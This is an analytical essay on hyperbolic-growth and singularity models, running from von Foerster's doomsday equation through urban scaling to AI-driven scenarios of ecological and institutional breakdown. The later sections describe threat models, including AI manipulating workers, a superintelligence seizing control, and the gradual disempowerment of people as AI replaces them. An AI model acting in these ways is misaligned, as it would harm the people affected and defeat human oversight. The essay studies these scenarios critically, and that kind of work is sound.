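Growth is faster than exponential if a larger population also grows by a higher percentage each year, perhaps because more people have more ideas about producing food. In the simplest version, dN/dt = kN², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 50 years, the second takes 25, the third 12.5, and so on. However many doublings there are, they take less than 100 years in total, so the population passes every finite number before the hundredth year is over. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The curve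 is a hyperbola,

N = C/(T − t),

where T is the date of the singularity and C is a constant.

No real population can become infinite, so something has to change before T, but the equation doesn't show what. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, treat such infinities as idealizations that signal an abrupt change of regime. People will take T as the date of a breakdown if they expect resources to run out, or of a breakthrough if they expect invention to keep ahead of every shortage.

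Which of them is right can't be determined from the date T, because a driver that speeds up both events equally doesn't change the odds between them, as in the two-clock model. If the yearly chances of AI and collapse both rose in inverse proportion to the time left until T, one of the two would be certain to happen before T, but we couldn't tell which from the date.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three researchers thought people might be different because they communicate, so a larger population could cooperate better against nature. They let the growth rate rise with the population, and the best fit was

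N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the simple hyperbola, and the estimates typically differed from it by only about 7%. The date works out as Friday, 13 November 2026, which would also have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and used the equation to get attention. His serious proposal was to limit the average family to just over two children.

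| Year | Formula, start of year (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists two follow-ups in the journal *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994. It fell behind soon afterwards, and 13 November 2026 passed with about 8.3 billion people alive.

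The acceleration had ended long before population crossed the curve. Johansen and Sornette put the peak growth rate, 2.1% a year, in 1970. Population took 123 years to go from 1 billion to 2 billion and 47 years to go from 2 billion to 4 billion. On the simple hyperbola, the next doubling, to 8 billion, should have taken about 26 years, but it took 48.

### Why the loop worked and then stopped

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993. He assumed that for most of history people lived near subsistence, so better technology raised the population rather than incomes. He also assumed that each person has some chance of inventing something useful, and that inventors build on what is already known. Together, these assumptions imply that population growth is proportional to the square of the population.

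Kremer's best evidence comes from comparing four regions that the sea separated for thousands of years: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. As Johansen and Sornette describe, the theory implies that technology should have advanced faster where there were more people, and it did. Four regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in population. Still, comparing regions can test a cause in a way that the shape of a single rising curve cannot.

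The mechanism also explains why the 1960 formula failed. The mechanism works only while families have more children as their incomes rise, and from the 1960s more and more families did not. The average woman now has about 2.2 children, close to the number von Foerster wanted. He had expected controlling birth rates to be extraordinarily difficult, but most countries lowered theirs through schooling, contraception and rising incomes rather than any central plan.

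In *1960*, the writer Scott Alexander (2019) says that this slowdown cancelled the singularity, but that AI might revive it because AI could turn money directly into researchers without anyone having more children. Jones's model of a shrinking population describes much the same feedback loop in reverse.

Some growth theory supports Alexander. Johansen and Sornette consider an economy with a constant population in which research depends on existing knowledge, raised to a power θ, and on capital, raised to a power β. If ideas get harder to find, θ can be below 1, and knowledge growing by itself would never become infinite. But knowledge makes the economy richer, which lets it spend more on research. Knowledge and capital together reach infinity at a finite date whenever θ + β is more than 1, as when θ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. AI that did research would presumably raise β, since laboratories could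 buy machines instead of waiting for new researchers to grow up and train, but nobody knows whether it would raise β enough to push the sum above 1.

### Cities that have to keep inventing

In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) looked for a similar loop by comparing cities of different sizes. They described each quantity as proportional to N^β, where N is now a city's population and β is a different number from the one in the research equation. Housing and jobs rise in proportion to population, so their β is about 1. Petrol stations have a β of 0.77, which means that a city twice as large needs only 1.7 times as many. Wealth and invention grow faster than population, with a β of 1.12 for total wages and 1.27 for patents in the United States, and 1.15 for the output of Chinese cities. Serious crime also grows faster than population,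 with a β of 1.16.

A city spends part of its output on keeping its existing residents and the rest on adding new ones. This gives the growth equation

dN/dt = aN^β − bN,

where a measures output and b measures upkeep. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually catches up with output and the city stops growing. If β is above 1, output per person rises with size while upkeep per person stays the same. A city above a certain size then grows faster and faster, and a city below that size shrinks. If a large city runs short of resources, a falls, and the city may find itself on the wrong side of the threshold. Each departure then lowers output per person for those who remain, so the decline feeds itself.

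The date of the singularity is easiest to find when upkeep is zero. Dividing both sides by N^β and adding up over time gives

N^(1−β) = N₀^(1−β) − (β − 1)at,

where N₀ is the population at the start. Because 1 − β is negative, the left side shrinks towards zero as N grows. It reaches zero, with N infinite, at the critical time

t_c = N₀^(1−β) / ((β − 1)a).

With β at 1.15, a city that starts ten times larger reaches its singularity in about 71% of the time (10^(−0.15)). Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that a large city would take a few decades. They think a major innovation can reset the equation and begin a new cycle of growth, but the next cycle starts with more people and so has less time. If every cycle multiplied the population by ten, each would last about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many cycles would then fit into 3.4 times the length of the first, so repeatedly postponing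 one singularity would lead to another.

That result assumes that a stays the same. An innovation that cut a by 29% along the way would keep the intervals equal, and Bettencourt and colleagues say that each innovation brings new parameters. The equation does not require the new parameters to be dangerous.

The evidence for the cycles is thin. Bettencourt and colleagues report that New York's growth accelerated in successively shorter periods, separated by brief slowdowns, and that the equation fits the city's history with β at 1.09. But New York City's population grew only about 12% between 1950 and 2020, from 7.9 million to 8.8 million. With β above 1, the equation gives a city no stable size, yet New York's population nearly leveled off while its suburbs continued to grow.

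Two assumptions probably explain this. The exponents come from comparing different cities at about the same time, which doesn't show that one city follows the same curve as it grows. Cities also grow largely by attracting people from elsewhere, which the world as a whole can't do.

### A later date from more data

Johansen and Sornette repeated von Foerster's exercise with population data up to 1998 and added stock market indices and estimates of world output. They reported a critical date of 2052, give or take 10 years, for both population and the economy. Their individual fits gave more scattered dates.

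| Data | Curve | Critical date |
|---|---|---|
| World population | Smooth | 2078 |
| World population | With oscillations, best fit | 2056 |
| World population | With oscillations, second fit | 2079 |
| S&P index of American shares | Smooth | 2067 |
| Dow Jones index | Smooth | 2068 |
| Dow Jones index | With oscillations, best fit | 2053 |

The oscillations are waves around the rising curve that shorten as the date approaches, each lasting a bit over a third as long as the one before. They could correspond to bursts of growth such as the industrial revolution. Adding them cut the typical error for population to about a quarter of its previous size, but a curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better, and there were few population figures to fit. The 10-year range comes from removing points from either end of the population data and refitting the curve. It doesn't include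 uncertainty about which curve to use.

The agreement between population and the economy is also weaker than it looks. For world output, Johansen and Sornette tried critical dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060, and found that the data fitted the curve quite satisfactorily. The data are therefore compatible with 2050 but are weak evidence for it. For the Dow, they rejected most of the fits because the oscillations were too fast or another fitted value lay outside a range they had set in advance, partly from their earlier work on stock market crashes. So it isn't very surprising that the remaining oscillations resembled those in the population data.

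Johansen and Sornette's curve for the Dow put the index between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, though they advised readers to be very sceptical of the later extrapolation. The Dow first passed 36,000 in 2021 and 40,000 in 2024. On 4 December 2026 it closed at about 50,761, and its high for the year was 54,744, according to finanzen.at's *Börse New York* (2026). It had risen by just under 6% a year on average from about 11,000 at the start of 2000, which is good growth but not the acceleration towards infinity that the curve described.

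Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed. They compared the slowdown to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it just before the speed would become infinite. Growth peaked about 80 years before the predicted date. Because 80 years is only 4% of the 2,000 years they studied, they took the slowdown as a sign that humanity was entering the transition.

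Under this defence, both faster and slower growth support the theory, so population data can hardly count against it. A large part of the growth also falls within that 4% of the time. On a simple hyperbola, a population would double three times between 80 years and 10 years before the singularity. Population growth therefore slowed when most of its predicted acceleration was still to come.

They describe a gloomy and a hopeful scenario for what comes after the date. In the gloomy one, a damaged planet brings on a severe recession, and rich communities live behind fortifications that keep everyone else out. In the hopeful one, people move to cleaner industry and come to value knowledge more than possessions, since one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. If people colonized other planets, growth might accelerate again towards a new singularity centuries later.

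### Burnout or awakening

The astrobiologists Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett (2022) extended the city model to whole planets. They suggest that a civilization eventually becomes so well connected that it behaves like one global city. It then needs innovations at shorter and shorter intervals, until it cannot produce them fast enough, which they call "asymptotic burnout". A civilization that foresees this could instead give up unlimited growth to keep its surroundings stable, which they call "homeostatic awakening". Wong and Bartlett suggest that astronomers may have found no sign of other civilizations because some burned out and others stopped expanding.

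We can use the city equation to estimate how near burnout might be. If a city of 10 million became part of a single connected city of 8 billion, its population would grow 800-fold. With β at 1.15, this would cut the critical time to about 37% of its previous length, or from 30 years to 11. Inventing something important every 11 years sounds difficult but possible. To reduce the interval to one year, the connected city would have to grow another 9 million-fold, which is impossible through population growth.

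AI could change this calculation, because millions of AI researchers might count as extra inhabitants of the global city. But they would also produce innovations faster. If AI made crises ten times as frequent and solutions ten times as fast, burnout would be no closer than before. The calculation also assumes that people who meet online generate wealth and trouble in the same way as people who share a city, and nobody has shown that.

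*Save 2050*, an August 2026 preprint by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, applies the idea to AI and ecological breakdown. They argue that large cities speed up economic growth, growth pays for AI, and AI adds to growth. All of this uses energy and materials, which pushes the climate and ecosystems towards tipping points. They think the limits on AI, the urban economy and the environment could arrive in the same period, and describe the three as "coupled rather than identical". They call it "plausible—though not established" that the AI and urban-economic singularities would fall in the same period. They also consider escape by interstellar migration, but think this route may be very narrow.

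That caution is justified, because the preprint describes the links without estimating their strength. The direct link from AI to the climate is still weak, since AI's own emissions are small. AI could affect the climate much more through economic growth. If it made the whole economy grow several times as fast, and the energy still came from fossil fuels, emissions could rise by far more than data centres alone would add.

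Zhang and colleagues want to build a public forecasting system in response. People and AI models could submit predictions, and the system would combine them into several possible futures. Users could ask about rush-hour traffic in Beijing on 5 July 2050, or describe an event and ask what would follow. The system would score forecasts against the facts where possible and use provisional measures for claims about distant decades.

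Such a system might show governments a coming crisis sooner, but a forecast can change the behaviour it describes, as von Foerster hoped his would. The designers also worry about forecasters who all rely on the same models and data. If thousands of predictions repeated one fitted curve, they would look like agreement but add no new evidence.

### How easily the dates move

Von Foerster and his colleagues tested their method by calculating how closely earlier forecasters could have predicted doomsday from the population data available in their time. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The estimates did not keep converging after the method was published. Later fits, which included the next 40 years of data, gave a later date, between 2052 and 2079.

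The same data can support very different dates. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web article that lets readers adjust the doomsday curve, reports a reasonably good fit with the singularity around 2100 if the exponent is 1.17. The curves for 2026 and 2100 are similar for most of history because 74 years make little difference to the time left when the singularity is more than a thousand years away.

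Another problem with city data is that β depends on where city boundaries are drawn. With β at 1.15, a city of 10 million produces about 14.1 times as much as a city of 1 million. Suppose the larger city's boundary leaves out 4.1 million commuters who work inside it. Counting them as residents would raise its population to 14.1 million without changing its output. Output per person would then be the same in both cities, so β would be 1 and there would be no singularity.

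Bettencourt and colleagues tried to avoid this by using metropolitan areas based on commuting in America and Europe, though their Chinese data used administrative units, and they agree that better boundaries are desirable. Even with the boundaries they chose, the likely range of β for output in 37 German cities ran from 1.03 to 1.23. At the lower end, a city ten times larger would have 93% as long before its next crisis, and at the upper end 59%. Bettencourt and West later wrote in *A unified theory of urban living* (2010) that it was unclear whether the pattern also held in places developing as rapidly as China and India, where data were poor or lacking. Increasingly frequent crises would also affect the most people in those places.

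Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, make a more basic objection. The infinity appears only if growth is continuous. Real populations grow one person at a time, and an equation that advances in steps gives a finite number after every step. For example, suppose N starts at 1 and grows by 0.1N² at each step. The continuous version reaches infinity at step 10, when the stepped version has reached only 6.1, but the stepped version still passes 16,000 by step 15. The objection therefore weakens the case for an exact date more than the case for runaway growth.

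### The date as a turning point

Some writers find similar dates by looking at a much longer history. One list of milestones runs from the formation of the Milky Way through the first mammals, farming and writing to the internet. Another starts with the origin of life. The gaps between milestones get shorter in both lists, and curves fitted to them put the singularity in 2029 for the first list and 2027 for the second.

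Andrey Korotayev and David LePoire, who edited a book on the subject in 2020, doubt that this acceleration leads to an explosion. They regard the date as an inflection, the point on an S-curve where change is fastest before it slows. Platt made a similar argument in 1965, but he thought change was at its fastest then. If Korotayev and LePoire are right, the pace of change is peaking in the 2020s, and the rest of the century should be calmer.

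The slowdown may already have begun. These curves imply that about five or six further milestones should have happened between 2000 and the start of 2026. The rise of AI might be one, but it is hard to think of four more that compare with writing or the industrial revolution. The lists may also exaggerate the earlier acceleration. People know more about recent centuries than about the first billion years of life, so they are more likely to record separate turning points in recent centuries.

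Population has clearly passed its inflection point. Its largest annual increase came around 1990, and its percentage growth peaked two decades earlier. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% in the 2010s. These figures support the general idea of an S-curve, but not the use of a singularity to date its midpoint. Bellina and colleagues explain that this method fails because the equations leave out resources, contraception and everything else that could slow growth, so they can't be used to predict when any of these will take effect.

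Slower growth wouldn't rule out either advanced AI or collapse. Carbon dioxide accumulates even if emissions stop rising, so a world economy that levelled off could still overheat the planet. AI research could also accelerate while the rest of the economy slowed, because AI companies need only a small share of the world's workers and, so far, only a small share of its electricity.

### From a diverging equation to a working AI

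Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, applied the same mathematics to AI alone. While people design AI, its level A grows exponentially. Once AI is as good as its human designers, it takes over their work, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA².

As an illustration, he measured AI by processor speed, assuming that it would double every 18 months and that the human brain was 100 times ahead. AI would take about 10 years to catch up and a little over 2 more to reach infinite speed, which would put the singularity around 2032.

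Kendiukhov admits that human intelligence relative to AI is extremely hard to measure, but the date of the singularity isn't very sensitive to this comparison. If the brain were 1,000 times ahead instead of 100, the singularity would come only five years later. The date depends much more on whether better AI designers speed up progress in proportion to their ability. If the rate of progress is proportional to A raised to any power above 1, the singularity still happens. But if a better designer raises the percentage growth rate only logarithmically, AI improves very quickly but remains finite at every date. Extrapolating processor speeds can't show how much better designers speed up progress, which is close to the question behind r in Chan and colleagues' account.

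The equation also stops describing a real system well before the singularity at T. In Kendiukhov's example, AI is at the human level 2.16 years before T. Its capability doubles each time half the remaining time passes, so each doubling takes less than three months once less than six months remain. At the six-month point, AI is only about 4.3 times as capable as a human designer. Three months is roughly the shortest training run that Chan and colleagues discuss, so after that point the equation would require new systems faster than anyone could train them. Doubling every three months would still be a 16-fold gain each year, which could be alarming, but growth would be exponential again, and chips or electricity could slow it further.

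In 2015, the climate economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in the economy. His tests depended on how easily computers can replace other inputs, especially workers. If they replace workers easily, productivity growth should accelerate, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of machines. Kendiukhov reports that the tests tended to show that the singularity was not near, but notes that Nordhaus did not distinguish an economy that grows to infinity by a definite date from one that merely accelerates.

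Nordhaus's data predate generative AI, so the result can't rule out a later acceleration. His method still suits the question better than fitting a single curve to 2,000 years of history, because each test measures a separate consequence of machines replacing people. It would also give some warning if the change took years rather than months to show up in economic statistics.

### What two similar curves can show

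Two quantities that rise together may share a cause, one may cause the other, or they may be unrelated. Almost any two accelerating quantities will fit hyperbolas that go to infinity in the same century. Some of the series also depend on each other. World output is population multiplied by output per person, and economists have so few records from early centuries that they estimate output partly from population. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that early population figures also come from statistical models.

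Bellina and colleagues add that different mechanisms can produce similar curves. In their models, population grows through pairs of people having children, while milestones come from combinations of any number of earlier developments. Both models produce hyperbolas, but the number of people becomes infinite in the first and the rate of new milestones in the second. American patents also come from combining earlier technologies, yet since about 1900 their number has grown only exponentially. If one accelerating process drove everything, patents are one of the places we would most expect to see it.

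A better test is whether the two processes move together when something disturbs their supposed cause. In 2020 the pandemic shrank the world economy by about 3% and carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5%, but the computing power used for the largest AI models kept growing. One unusual year is weak evidence, and a long depression would surely hurt AI as well, but it suggests that emissions depend more on economic growth than AI research does.

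The common-cause view fits the past better than the present. For most of history, larger populations probably produced more technology, and technology supported larger populations, which cleared more land. Wealth from the same growth later paid for both power stations and computers. The causes of AI progress and ecological damage have since become easier to separate. A government can replace coal with solar power without slowing chip design, or limit the largest training runs without changing people's diets.

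## The case that the arrival of AI would itself cause breakdown

Advanced AI could itself cause ecological or social breakdown, even if AI progress and ecological damage no longer share a cause. It could expand industry until waste builds up faster than the planet can absorb it, or change work and government faster than societies can adapt.

### Companies selected for growth

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo makes the ecological version of this case in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). In his thought experiment, engineers already know how to make a superintelligence pursue the goals they give it. Governments support markets but interfere with them as little as possible, and companies hand more and more of their decisions to machines. Pueyo thinks this could ruin everyone, including the companies' owners, because competition would end up determining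 what the machines pursue.

He describes a process like natural selection. Take two companies of equal size that each earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays half of this to its owners and grows by 5% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 10%. After 30 years the second company is four times as large as the first. Companies that pursue growth therefore come to make up most of the economy, even if nobody chooses growth as a goal for the whole economy.

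Pueyo writes the earnings that all companies together keep for reinvestment as

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g.

F is the value of what the companies produce, which depends on natural resources, labour, capital and the state of the environment. L is the amount of labour and w is the wage. K is capital, such as buildings and machines, i is the rate at which companies pay dividends and interest to households, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. g is net tax.

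In an invented example, companies produce output worth 100. They pay 55 in wages, 15 to the households that own or lend the capital, and 10 in tax, and they spend 15 on replacing worn-out machines, which leaves 5 for expansion. If competition pushed wages down to 20, payments to those households to zero and tax to 5, companies would have 60 for expansion, but the extra 55 would come from the money people live on.

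Pueyo argues that wages would fall because machines could replace many workers and AI could manipulate the rest into working harder for less. Some human labour might remain, since people could be cheaper than machines for simple physical work. They consist of common elements that nature recycles, while machines use scarce metals. He expects payments to households to fall because automated trading systems already make many investment decisions, which leaves owners with little to contribute. A company with no owners, or one owned by other companies, could keep all its profits and outgrow its rivals. Taxes would depend on what governments could negotiate with the companies they were competing to attract.

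It is hard to see who would buy the products if people had so little money. Pueyo answers that companies would buy machines from one another to expand, and that this growth "would serve no purpose".

Greater efficiency wouldn't protect the environment in such an economy. If a company halves the energy it needs for each product and then makes three times as many products, it uses 50% more energy. This is an extreme case of the rebound effect, and Pueyo expects it to cause ecological disruption everywhere. He thinks advanced technology could get around most other shortages by using more energy, for example to recover metals scattered in the environment, which would leave energy and waste heat as the remaining limits.

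The argument assumes that companies depend on retained earnings to grow. AI companies have grown mostly on money from investors, who expect a return and can refuse to supply more. Pueyo could reply that machines will eventually do the investing too. Owners might also order an obedient superintelligence to pay them. Their company would then grow more slowly than its rivals, but the owners would be ruined only if larger companies outbid them for something they needed, such as land or energy. So the argument depends on scarcity as much as on competition. Pueyo concedes that if every company maximized its own growth, the economy as a whole might not grow as fast as possible.

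Some evidence supports a rebound effect, but not one this large. In 2021, Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed studies of whole economies and concluded that rebounds may cancel more than half of the energy that efficiency saves. Total energy use rises only if rebounds exceed the savings.

Pueyo doubts that regulation would work, partly because nobody knows how to write rules for such a variety of software. This is a better objection to regulating AI than to regulating pollution, because a government could tax energy or limit emissions without understanding the software that runs a factory. His stronger worry is that governments would already depend on the companies too heavily to impose such measures.

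### Factories that build factories

Pueyo doesn't estimate how fast such an economy would expand. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tried to in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, written for the research organisation Forethought. They describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching through their phones and advising them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that more productive workers, better-run companies and people moving from office work to manual work would together raise physical output about tenfold. In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. In the third, tiny machines build things on an atomic scale, much as Drexler imagined.

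The second stage matters most for the environment, because industry could then multiply without waiting for more people. Davidson and Hadshar estimate its initial speed in two ways. The first uses the fact that American manufacturers own about $2 of buildings and equipment for every $1 of value they add in a year. Factories that made only more factories would therefore double in about two years, or about one year if AI ran them better. The second assumes a $100,000 robot that works day and night and does $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Factories take longer than that to build, which brings the estimated doubling time to about a year again. By comparison, the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years.

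They expect the pace to increase as manufacturers gain experience. In other industries, costs have typically halved after one to five doublings of production. If robots followed this pattern, their number would eventually double in days or weeks.

The physicist Damon Binder reached a similar initial rate using tables of what each industry buys from the others. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he puts the doubling time at about a year even under heavy regulation, and argues that competition would make restraint unstable. Someone who reposted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The same objection applies to Davidson and Hadshar. They assume robots that can match people at every physical task, which nobody has built, and they admit that one type of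 equipment that improved slowly could hold back all the rest.

They are less worried than Pueyo about scarce materials, because past shortages have led people to find substitutes and the human body shows that a capable machine can be made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Like Pueyo, they expect energy to set the limit. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 100 trillion robots, if each used as much power as a human body. But solar panels that converted a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover a quarter of the planet to supply that much, an area nearly as large as all its land. Most forests and farms would therefore be gone well before the robots reached that limit.

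### How long growth could continue before the heat mattered

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a car or trains an AI model. People now use about 20 terawatts (TW). Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that this adds about 0.04 watts to each square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. Waste heat is negligible today, but it would continue after people stopped emitting carbon dioxide.

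A planet's temperature settles where it radiates as much energy as it receives, and the energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If waste heat equals a fraction x of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, Balbi and Lingam's equation gives a warming of

ΔT = T₀[(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1],

where T₀ is the present average of about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. The Earth absorbs about 121,000 TW, so waste heat would reach 1% of this at about 1,200 TW, 60 times what people use now. The equation then gives a warming of about 0.7°C. The real figure would probably be higher, because the equation leaves out changes such as melting ice that amplify warming. At 2.4 watts per square metre, the extra heating would be almost as strong as that from today's greenhouse gases.

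Getting there takes ln(60) / ln(1 + a) years, where a is the yearly growth rate. The table also gives the time until waste heat alone would cause 6°C of warming, a level at which biodiversity collapses worldwide in one set of ecological models.

| Growth in energy use | Time to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight | Time to reach 6°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 410 years | 630 years |
| 3% a year | 140 years | 210 years |
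| 30% a year | 16 years | 24 years |
| Doubling every year | 6 years | 9 years |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grows by 1% to 3% a year, a planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of when that growth began. At those rates, people would have plenty of time to notice and slow down. Faster growth matters only if something like an AI-driven industrial explosion happens.

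Even then, the warning might come late. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. If that number doubled every year and each robot used 100 watts, the robots would use about 10 TW after 20 years, half as much as people use today. Ten years later they would use more than 10,000 TW, enough to warm the Earth by about 6°C. These figures leave out the energy their factories would use.

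Greater efficiency would delay the problem. If everything needed a tenth as much energy, the limit would be reached 78 years later at 3% annual growth, but only 9 years later at 30%. Solar power could also help, because the sunlight would have reached the Earth anyway, though dark panels absorb light that would otherwise have been reflected back to space. Perfect panels would cause about 30% as much heating as nuclear fusion for the same amount of energy. Real panels need several times the area, which could cancel the advantage.

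Moving industry into space is the most complete technical solution, provided it doesn't send its energy back to Earth. At 3% growth, people would have more than a century to move it before waste heat reached the 1% level. At 30%, they would have 16 years and would need much of that time to build the rockets. Balbi and Lingam mention that people could also reflect sunlight away with particles or giant shades in orbit. But at 30% growth, the amount of sunlight to block would double every 2.6 years, leaving less and less for crops.

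Limiting energy use on Earth would be simpler. Pueyo accepts that an economy could keep growing in money terms without using more energy, for example by selling online services. But a country that limited its energy use might fall behind one that didn't, so governments would probably need to agree on a limit.

The heating follows from well-established physics, but it is conjecture that AI would push energy use anywhere near these levels. The small emissions of present data centres are poor evidence either way. If energy use did rise that far, mining and construction would probably destroy ecosystems well before the heat did.

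### Whether institutions would fail first

Governments and companies might break down long before the planet overheated. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues that this breakdown is the main danger from AI. Once AI was as good as human experts, people could copy it into billions of artificial workers. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, doubling both labour and capital doubles output, so the economy could grow extremely fast. The commentary warns of "potential state collapse" as 5,000 years of economic history happen in a couple of months. Superintelligence would arrive later, when the institutions needed to control it were already failing.

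The foundation's own argument suggests that a couple of months is much too short, because the foundation expects capital to limit growth. If output depends on labour and capital in the way economists often assume, with labour receiving 60% of income, ten times as many workers using the same buildings and machines would produce only about four times as much (10^0.6). Further growth would require more buildings and machines. World output has grown perhaps 10,000-fold in 5,000 years, which is about 13 doublings. At Davidson and Hadshar's initial rate, this would take 13 years. That would still be alarming, but parliaments would have time to pass many laws.

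The order of events is also uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion, because AI research is easier to automate than physical work. If AI went from human level to superintelligence within months, as in the fastest scenarios Chan and colleagues discuss, most offices would barely have begun to change by then. The foundation's order is more likely if AI improves slowly enough for companies to adopt each generation before the next appears.

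*AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays, calls AI's indirect effects on institutions an enormous blind spot in AI safety. A later part gives the example of ride-sharing. Smartphones connected drivers directly with passengers, and ratings served some of the purposes of taxi licences. Many cities changed their rules despite sometimes violent resistance. This is good evidence that technology can overturn an institution quickly, but weaker evidence that states would collapse, because the cities kept working.

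Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that AGI could make a state too strong, by giving it overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, or too weak, by making private groups so capable that the government lost its authority. Only the loss of authority comes close to collapse as Steel and colleagues define it, since an overly strong state could end freedom while transport and the courts kept working.

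### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The paper argues that they also have a less visible but more important influence, because these institutions need them to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate people and to avoid angering too many of them. Those reasons would weaken if AI did the work and guarded the government, and taxes came from the profits of AI's owners.

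The same could happen in culture. A belief that badly harmed its followers used to have trouble spreading, because the groups that held it tended to fail. If AI systems spread beliefs among people and among themselves, a belief could spread even if it badly harmed the people who held it.

The obvious remedies could weaken people's position elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would have money, but they would depend on the government, which would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from one system to another.

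"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income today, and their income then grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 20%. After 20 years they would be 49% richer, but their share of income would have fallen to 4%. They could live comfortably if food and housing stayed cheap. But if companies run by AI wanted the same land and energy, and food became three times as expensive, people would be much worse off. Pueyo makes the same point, citing the role of biofuels in recent famines. Relative disempowerment could permanently deprive humanity of much of its potential without causing a collapse, while absolute disempowerment could end in starvation.

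The best evidence for this comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states rely less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Several Gulf monarchies allow their citizens little political power but give them generous services. Oil wealth therefore supports the claim that people can lose influence, but not that a rich state would let its citizens starve. Even oil states need human officials and police, so nobody knows how a state would treat people it didn't need at all.

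In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects AI to create new, opposing political groups, one of people whose jobs depend on AI and one of people who have lost work or freedom to it. Their conflict could stop disempowerment or become violent.

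Jedlička is right that a self-reinforcing process need not grow without limit. If each loss of influence leads to a further loss half as large, the total settles at twice the first loss (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). The total grows without limit only if each loss leads to another at least as large. Protests, strikes and new laws all reduce the ratio of each loss to the one before, but no one has measured that ratio.

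The British government sent troops against the Luddites and the machines stayed, so his historical examples are less encouraging than they might seem. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest. Resistance therefore has a better chance while governments still need human soldiers, who can refuse an order to shoot.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by people expecting advanced AI, whether or not the AI arrives. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. If people abandoned careers, attacked data centres or started a war because they thought superintelligence was near, the expectation of advanced AI could cause collapse before the AI arrived.

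### Many small harms and one trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, suggests that harms from AI could build up the way many small emissions build up to cause most of the damage from climate change. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many lesser harms gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligence suddenly seizing control.

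Her illustration is set in 2040. Personalized propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories can design dangerous germs, and governments watch everybody. Automation has also eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Each of these problems makes the others harder to solve. People who don't trust official advice, for instance, would be slower to follow it in an epidemic.

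An invented example shows why several moderate problems could be so dangerous together. Suppose an attack on the power grid leads to collapse only if the backup generators, the food reserves and public order all fail. If each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of collapse is 1 in 1,000. If years of damage have tripled each chance to 30%, the chance of collapse is 27 in 1,000, which is 27 times as high.

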